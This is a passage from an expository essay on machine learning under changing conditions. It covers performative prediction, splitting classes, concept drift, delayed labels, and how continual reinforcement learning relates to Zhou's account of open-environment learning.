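$$\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,D(\theta))=\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,D(\phi))+\big[\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,D(\theta))-\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,D(\phi))\big].$$

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use "learning" for reducing the first part and "steering" for reducing the second. A video platform can learn what viewers like or steer them towards tastes that are easier to predict. Either lowers its error, so a low error does not show that the platform understands its viewers.

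*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) shows that the same framework covers adversaries. When a bank starts using a model to approve loans, some customers change their payment patterns to get a better score. The regret bounds for changing distributions still hold, because they don't depend on where the losses come from. But they compare the bank's model with other models only on the applications the bank received. A different model would have attracted different applications, so low regret does not mean that the bank chose a good model.

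### Classes that split and labels that come late

When a health centre gets a CT scanner, it can separate patients it had labelled "pneumonia" into those with pneumonia and those with lung cancer. The label set grows, but the patients are the same. A method such as EULAC, which subtracts the training data from unlabelled data, finds nothing left over because the cancer patients were already in the training data under the wrong label. Zhou mentions such hidden classes but describes the research on them as "very preliminary".

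The definition of a class can also change. If foresters begin to count trees with early infections as diseased, $P(y\mid x)$ changes even though the trees have not. Formally, this is concept drift, and a forgetting factor would slowly discard the old examples. Relabelling them under the new definition would be better, because the readings are still valid.

Late labels change none of the four parts, since they affect only what the learner knows, but they can do as much harm as faster drift. In the earlier example, where the signal rises by 0.01 per reading, the best window had 27 readings and a squared error of 0.055. If the learner gets each value 30 readings late, the best window shrinks to about 16 readings and the error rises to 0.21. *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (2020) notes that labels are often unavailable altogether and concludes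 that supervised methods do not scale to real-time use.

### The contrast with reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Zhou argues that this differs from open-environment learning because a change in the environment can invalidate the agent's earlier exploration. He grants that some agents can adapt, but only if changes are neither frequent nor continuous.

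This describes an agent trained for one fixed environment, but reinforcement learning also covers agents that keep learning. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lets every part of the problem change over time, including the available actions, the observations, the rewards and how the environment responds. These correspond roughly to Zhou's labels, features, objective and distribution. The paper also classifies changes by cause: passive changes happen whatever the agent does, active changes depend on its actions, and hybrid changes combine both. This classification separates a drought (passive) from the effects of spraying (active), but Zhou's four kinds do not.

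The review also shows that an environment with changing rules is equivalent to a fixed one in which time is a hidden variable. For an inspection robot, low sap flow means disease in summer and dormancy in winter. If the description includes the date, the rules never change, and last winter's experience remains useful. But if a new pest arrives in year twelve, the robot has no experience of that year, so including the date helps no more than giving an unknown disease a frequency of zero. Learning is impossible when change is arbitrary, as the review notes, but it describes work that allows continuous change at a limited rate, which Zhou's account leaves out.

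The two fields also overlap in the other direction. Kehrenberg and colleagues treat performative prediction as a special case of reinforcement learning in which each action deploys a model. *Continual Learning* (2023) points out that even in a fixed environment, an agent that improves its behaviour reaches new situations and so changes its own data.

Zhou's contrast is more accurate as a description of current methods. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) still calls research on continual reinforcement learning "relatively nascent" and says one algorithm is unlikely to perform well in every environment.
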